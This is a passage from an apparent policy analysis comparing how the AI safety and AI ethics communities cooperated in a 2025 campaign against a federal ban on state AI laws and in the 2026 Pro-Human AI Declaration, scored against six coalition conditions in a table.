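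The reasons critics have given publicly are more general and mostly older. Gebru and Torres regard AI safety as part of the project to build AGI, and Maréchal warned progressives about the influence of effective altruist money. The Future of Life Institute is an obvious target for both objections. It organised the pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the declaration, helped found the coalition, and pays for part of IASEAI's work. Its wealth comes mostly from one cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Its organising and funding make it a very effective convenor, but people who distrusted it in 2023 have little reason to see its later projects as neutral.

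Mitchell made this objection but still sits on the IASEAI Council. IASEAI may be easier to join because it is a membership association with scientific committees, and Council members don't have to endorse a ban on superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers, the Economic Security Project and the campaign group Ekō belong to both political networks, having joined AI Now's coalition in 2025 and signed the declaration in 2026. If the networks ever combine, these three organisations are the most likely to arrange it.

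### Two campaigns compared

Organisations from both communities took part in the campaign against the ban on state laws, but the best-known AI ethics bodies seem to have stayed out of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The table shows how each effort scores on the six conditions drawn from earlier movements.

| Condition | Campaign against the ban, 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
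| One specific demand that each side wants anyway | Yes: remove one clause from one bill | No: more than 30 principles and a shared account of what AI should be for |
| A bridge-builder who had worked with both communities | Unknown: several groups organised separately | Doubtful: the convenor belongs to AI safety, though three signatories also work with AI Now |
| A threat or opportunity that affects both | Yes: the ban would have blocked both kinds of law | Weak: general public anger at AI companies, with no vote or deadline |
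| Broad organisations join early and often | Mostly: civil rights groups, unions and state officials were prominent | Mostly: unions, churches and consumer groups joined, but at a safety organisation's invitation |
| Partners have resources to spare, and the richer one shapes the demands | Unknown: there was no common budget | Unknown: nobody has published the drafts or the costs |
| Looser cooperation where partners disagree more | Yes: separate letters, testimony and lobbying | Partly: signing required little work, but it meant endorsing a long text |

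The scores fit the predictions. The campaign with a single demand and a common threat attracted both communities, while the one with a long statement of shared beliefs did not visibly attract established AI ethics bodies. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute also only had to oppose the same clause, which is easier than agreeing on a programme, as the Albuquerque signatories and the Group of Ten would have recognised.

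Two cases are too few to test six conditions, and both were famous enough to leave records. The difference between them might depend on who convened each effort. If Public Citizen or the Economic Security Project had organised the New Orleans meeting, AI Now might have signed the same principles. But AI Now would probably have fought the ban even if the Future of Life Institute had led the campaign, because it stood to lose the state laws it cared about. A clearer test will come when a legislature votes on a bill that would create new duties for AI companies, and one community is offered most of what it wants.
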